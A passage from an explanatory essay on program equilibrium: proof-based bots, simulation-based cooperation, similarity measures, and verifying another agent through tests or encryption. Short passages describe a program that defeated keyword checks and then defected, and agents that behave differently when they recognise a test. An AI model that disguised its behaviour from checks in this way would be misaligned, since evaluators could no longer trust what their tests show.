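3. Anyone who knows how the programs work can go through steps 1 and 2 within arithmetic. Arithmetic therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
4. Löb's theorem, which the Troll Bridge argument also relied on, turns this into a proof of "A and B" itself.
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

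Step 4 relies on Löb's theorem, which avoids the regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell outline the idea in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). If a program verifies the sentence "If this sentence is verified, the programs will cooperate", it has established both the sentence and its "if" part, so it can verify that both programs will cooperate. FairBots that verify this do cooperate. So if the sentence is verified, the programs cooperate, which is what the sentence states. This argument verifies the sentence, so the programs cooperate.

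A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Critch proved in 2019 that the argument still works if each program checks only proofs up to some sufficiently large length. When Critch and colleagues presented the problem to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

The same reasoning can produce mutual defection. Suppose each program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two such programs prove that both will defect, and so they do, even though each looks more generous than FairBot. The five steps are still valid if we swap "cooperate" and "defect", because the logic does not depend on which outcome is better.

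FairBot largely supports the claim that only behaviour matters. It cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different proof systems. But it responds only to behaviour that it can prove. If two opponents would both cooperate but one has code too tangled to analyse, FairBot defects against that one and cooperates with the other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network.

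FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which costs it $1,000. LaVictoire and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to defend exploiting such programs. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital but didn't, so one could describe it as a player that always cooperates. Still, nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by spreading it.

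Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things: that the other program will cooperate with it, and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator. The second test is Alice's question about what Bob would do if she defected, but PrudentBot answers it by checking how he treats a different program. Barasz and colleagues show that if a program decides by proofs of this general kind but doesn't consider a third program, it can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with the unconditional cooperator.

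### Spurious proofs about acts not taken

Alice's program could instead reason directly about her own acts. *Decision Theories* examines the most obvious way to do this. For each act, the program looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I do this, I get that much", then takes the act with the highest proven payoff.

Suppose that a program gets $1 for output *a* and $10 for output *b*. It should prove both facts and choose *b*. But it could also go through these steps:

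1. Prove that it will output *a*.
2. Prove "if I output *a*, I get $1".
3. Prove "if I output *b*, I get $0".
4. Output *a*, because $1 is more than $0.

The third statement is true, though it looks false, because the program doesn't output *b*, and in the logic it uses, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. Every line is therefore true, yet the program has forgone $9. Spurious proofs like this one can concern only acts that the program doesn't perform, because otherwise the "if" part would be true.

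The same thing could happen to Alice against a Bob who matches her. Her program might prove that it will defect, and from this that if it cooperates, Bob will defect. Cooperating would then appear to be worth nothing and defecting $1,000, so the program would defect, making what it proved true. Whether this happens depends partly on the order in which the program finds its proofs, and others could exploit that. Two readers of *Decision Theories* constructed cases of this. In one, someone has written the proof searcher to find the bad proof first, and in the other, the game's own code misleads a searcher that has not been rigged.

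One repair is to make the program perform any act that it proves it won't perform. If its logic is consistent, the program can then never prove that it will avoid an act, which removes the first step of the spurious argument. The agent at the Troll Bridge had an emergency rule of this kind, and the troll exploited it.

Critch and colleagues describe a safer program, which cooperates if it can prove the single conditional "if I cooperate, the other cooperates". This is close to what the defender of LDT wanted Alice to know about Bob. A false "if" part can't cause an error, because the program cooperates once it finds the proof, which makes the "if" part true. It cooperates with copies of itself and with FairBot. Because it never evaluates what would happen if it defected, it also cooperates with someone who cooperates unconditionally, provided it can prove that he does. If Alice wants to know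 Bob's whole response function, she has to reason about an act she won't perform, and having all of his code doesn't give her a way to do that.

### Running the other program

Instead of proving something about Bob's code, a program can run it. The simplest version runs Bob's code with its own code as the input and copies the result. If Bob's program does the same, neither finishes, because each waits for the other's result. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having the program cooperate outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise run Bob's code and copy the result.

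If Alice and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.01, hers may run his, which may run hers, and so on. Each run has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain is 100 runs long on average. It always ends with a program that cooperates without running another, and every earlier program copies that act, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to "tit for tat", the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

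Now suppose Bob submits this program and Alice submits one that always defects. His program cooperates outright 1% of the time. Otherwise it runs hers, sees a defection and defects. Her expected payoff is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If she had submitted a program that always cooperates, she would have got $1,000,000. Of the four response functions, Bob's program is "match" with probability 0.99 and "always cooperate" with probability 0.01, so cooperating gets her an expected 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $1,000, or $989,000, more than defecting. With these payoffs, always cooperating does better than always defecting as long as ε is below 0.999.

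Oesterheld's program fits the claim about behaviour best of all these programs, because its behaviour doesn't depend on how the other program works. Cooper and colleagues write that "two programs that act the same are treated the same". It would do equally well with a sealed copy of Alice's program that it could run but not read.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, examines whether this program cooperates with the others. It cooperates with FairBot, with the program that proves the single conditional, and with a version of PrudentBot that tolerates its occasional unconditional cooperation. Those three also cooperate with one another, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four. Programs that search for proofs can therefore cooperate with a program that only imitates, without their programmers having agreed on any code.

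With three players, the method may never finish. If each program simulates both of the others, every run can start two more, and with ε = 0.01 the chance that the process ever finishes is only about 1%. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the number of levels of simulation in advance. Each simulated program receives the sequence with its beginning removed, so it has fewer levels left to run. They prove a "folk theorem" that, with this shared randomness, such programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that leave every player better off than if the others punished her as harshly as they could.

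Without shared randomness, the folk theorem fails for some games. In one example, three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold. They get 10 each if all cooperate, but a pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14, unless both of the others hire lawyers. If one pirate decides at random and runs off three-quarters of the time, the other two simulate her separately and may get different results. They often don't both hire lawyers, so she averages more than 10.6 pieces. Cooper and colleagues prove that the theorem still holds without shared randomness in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the others do. Alice and Bob's game is one of these, since Bob's cooperation adds $1,000,000 to Alice's payoff and her own defection adds $1,000.

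### One number for similarity

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld, Conitzer and others, describes a game in which the programs get much less information than in the previous model. Two people each submit a policy, and each policy receives only one number, which measures how different the two policies are. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to see that they come from the same code base.

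Suppose each policy is given a number, and cooperates if the number is no higher than its threshold and defects otherwise. The number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each player and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. Alice could try to defect a little more often by lowering her threshold to 0.9. The gap would then be 0.1, so her policy would defect whenever her noise was above 0.8, which is 20% of the time. Bob's would defect whenever his noise was above 0.9, which is 10% of the time. With the standard payoffs, Alice would gain $200 on average from her own defections but lose $100,000 from Bob's, so she does better to keep her threshold at 1.

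The main theorem covers any two-player game in which the available policies include all threshold policies. Some measure of difference makes a given pair of strategies an equilibrium if and only if each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself against an opponent trying to minimise her payoff. Players who see only a single number for how different they are can therefore sustain as many outcomes in equilibrium as players who can read each other's code.

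But the theorem lets us choose the measure to suit the outcome. In the proof, the number is 0 if both players submit the intended policies and 1 if either submits anything else. This is much like CliqueBot with a mediator doing the comparison, and it need not resemble similarity in any ordinary sense. A second theorem adds more natural conditions. The game must be symmetric, with payoffs that add up as in Alice's dilemma. The measure must treat the players alike, be lowest for copies, and reveal little about the policy behind a high value. Any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on then gives both players the same payoff. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so neither theorem guarantees cooperation.

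The experiments tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. Two networks played a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which players could cooperate to different degrees. Full cooperation gave each player −1 and full defection −5. The networks took turns learning the best reply to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. In another 28 runs, the experimenters first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77.

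These results show that networks that already cooperate with copies can keep some of that cooperation as they learn, but not that networks discover the idea on their own. The networks cooperated almost fully after preliminary training, then soon unlearned part of this behaviour. The paper also warns that learning to tell copies from random opponents may not prepare a network for an opponent trained to defect.

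### The channel that AlienDT lacks

Alice's program affects Bob's in all these games, because his program reads hers, runs it or receives a number that depends on it. A causal decision theorist who expected Bob to submit FairBot would submit FairBot too, since her choice would cause Bob's program to cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* says that it takes the point of view of the people who submit the policies partly to avoid the philosophical dispute about how the agents themselves should choose.

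| Bob's program | What it needs from Alice | Does it treat programs that behave alike in the same way? | How her choice of program affects his act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | Her exact text | No | He reads it |
| **FairBot** | Code it can prove things about | Only if it finds the proofs | He reads it |
| **Oesterheld's program** | A copy it can run | Yes | He runs it |
| **Similarity threshold** | One trustworthy number | Depends on the measure | The number changes |
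| **AlienDT** | Unspecified | Unspecified | No channel specified |

FairBot and Oesterheld's program therefore support the part of the argument that concerns code. They can treat opponents with very different code the same way, and Oesterheld's program runs its opponent without examining the code. But they don't show that Alice should cooperate with AlienDT. The results on simulation apply if AlienDT chooses by running a model of Alice, but not if it has never had any information about her. In that case, the theories disagree about AlienDT just as they disagree about a twin in another room.

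One participant in the 2012 discussion objected to saying that programs which swap code cooperate "without communication". They argued that each program can run the other's code and converse with the copy, so the two communicate more than players usually do. The reply was that the programs can swap code long before they choose. Explorers in distant parts of the universe, for example, may be too far apart to signal in time but could still coordinate if they had swapped code before leaving. Even so, the explorers had a way to swap code, which AlienDT may never have had.

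### What records and tests leave open

If Alice has neither Bob's code nor a copy she can run, she may have to rely on his record. Suppose he has played 100 games, and he and his opponent cooperated in every one. He would have this record whether he always cooperates or always matches his opponent's move, so it shouldn't change her odds between the two, and a thousand more games like these wouldn't help. Yet she should defect if he always cooperates and cooperate if he matches her move.

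A more varied record helps only up to a point. If Bob defected in exactly the games where his opponent did, we know he doesn't always cooperate. But his choices might still not depend on his opponents' choices, for example if the organisers paired people with similar habits. No game shows what he would have done if the same opponent had chosen differently.

An experimenter could try to fill the gap by tossing a coin to decide what each opponent does. If Bob can't see or predict the toss, his choices won't follow it, and the test will correctly show that he doesn't respond to acts as such. But the test can't detect the link that matters under FDT. It would give the same result for Alice's exact copy, because the coin would decide Alice's act instead of her decision function.

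Alice could instead run Bob's program against a random selection of opponents and see what it does with each. This tests his response to programs, which is what matters in a program game. The method is fairly good at identifying a program that always defects, or one that runs its opponents and copies their moves, but it is bad at identifying CliqueBot, which defects against every program except an exact copy of itself. Unless the sample happened to include a copy, CliqueBot would look like a constant defector even after a thousand tests.

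Bob is even harder to test if he decides at random. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Alice has $3 and can keep it or send it to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob can keep everything or return $4. Suppose that Alice first runs Bob's program once and sends the money only if that run returns $4, and that Bob keeps everything a quarter of the time. He passes the test with probability 0.75 and then averages $3, so his expected payoff is $2.25, more than the $2 he would get by always returning $4.

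If Alice runs his program twice, on independent random numbers, and requires both runs to be fair, he passes with probability 0.5625 and averages only about $1.69, so he does better to be fair every time. Two tests are enough to deter him here, but they don't reveal how often he is greedy. A program that misbehaves 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests.

Tests are also useless if Bob can recognise them, and a person building a reputation usually can tell a test from the real choice. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed avoid this problem. A simulated program can't detect how many levels of simulation lie above it, so it can't distinguish a test from the real choice.

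### Disclosing behaviour but not code

Bob has a strong reason to disguise his response function. If he always defects but persuades Alice that he matches, he gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. As he remembered it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

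Honest agents may also want to keep their code private. A person who would give in to a large enough threat does best if others believe that she never gives in, but anyone who read her code would know how large the threat had to be. Oesterheld adds that complete openness can make bad outcomes stable as well as good ones, since players who can read each other's code can also commit to punishing each other. He expects that agents will usually see only part of each other's code. For example, one might know the prompt given to a language model but not the model's weights.

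Cooper and colleagues describe work by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who adapt Oesterheld's program so that players can commit to revealing private information if the others do too. The economist Robin Hanson has described another idea, which is to put copies of both agents in a sealed computer where they can inspect each other's code. Each copy may report only "make the deal", "don't" or "maybe", and everything else is then deleted.

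A cryptographic version needs no trusted computer. It relies on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute with encrypted data without being able to read it:

1. Bob encrypts his code with his own key and sends it to Alice.
2. Alice runs a checking program on the encrypted code. The checker answers a yes-or-no question about how Bob behaves and adds her digital signature. She can't read the answer, because it is still encrypted.
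3. She sends the result to Bob, who decrypts it, makes sure that it contains only one answer and a signature, and sends it back.
4. Alice recognises her signature, which Bob can't forge, and so knows that the answer came from her checker.

Alice learns one fact about Bob's behaviour and nothing else about his code. But Bob can't see which question she asked, so she might use it to find out whether he gives in to blackmail. Alice also needs some separate assurance that the code Bob encrypted is the code he will use.

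If Bob doesn't randomise, two yes-or-no answers are enough to tell which of the four response functions he has. But to write the checker, Alice must decide what input to give Bob's code when she asks what he would do if she defected. If she gives it a different program that defects, she learns how Bob treats a different opponent. If she gives it her own program and it cooperates, she learns only how he responds to cooperation.
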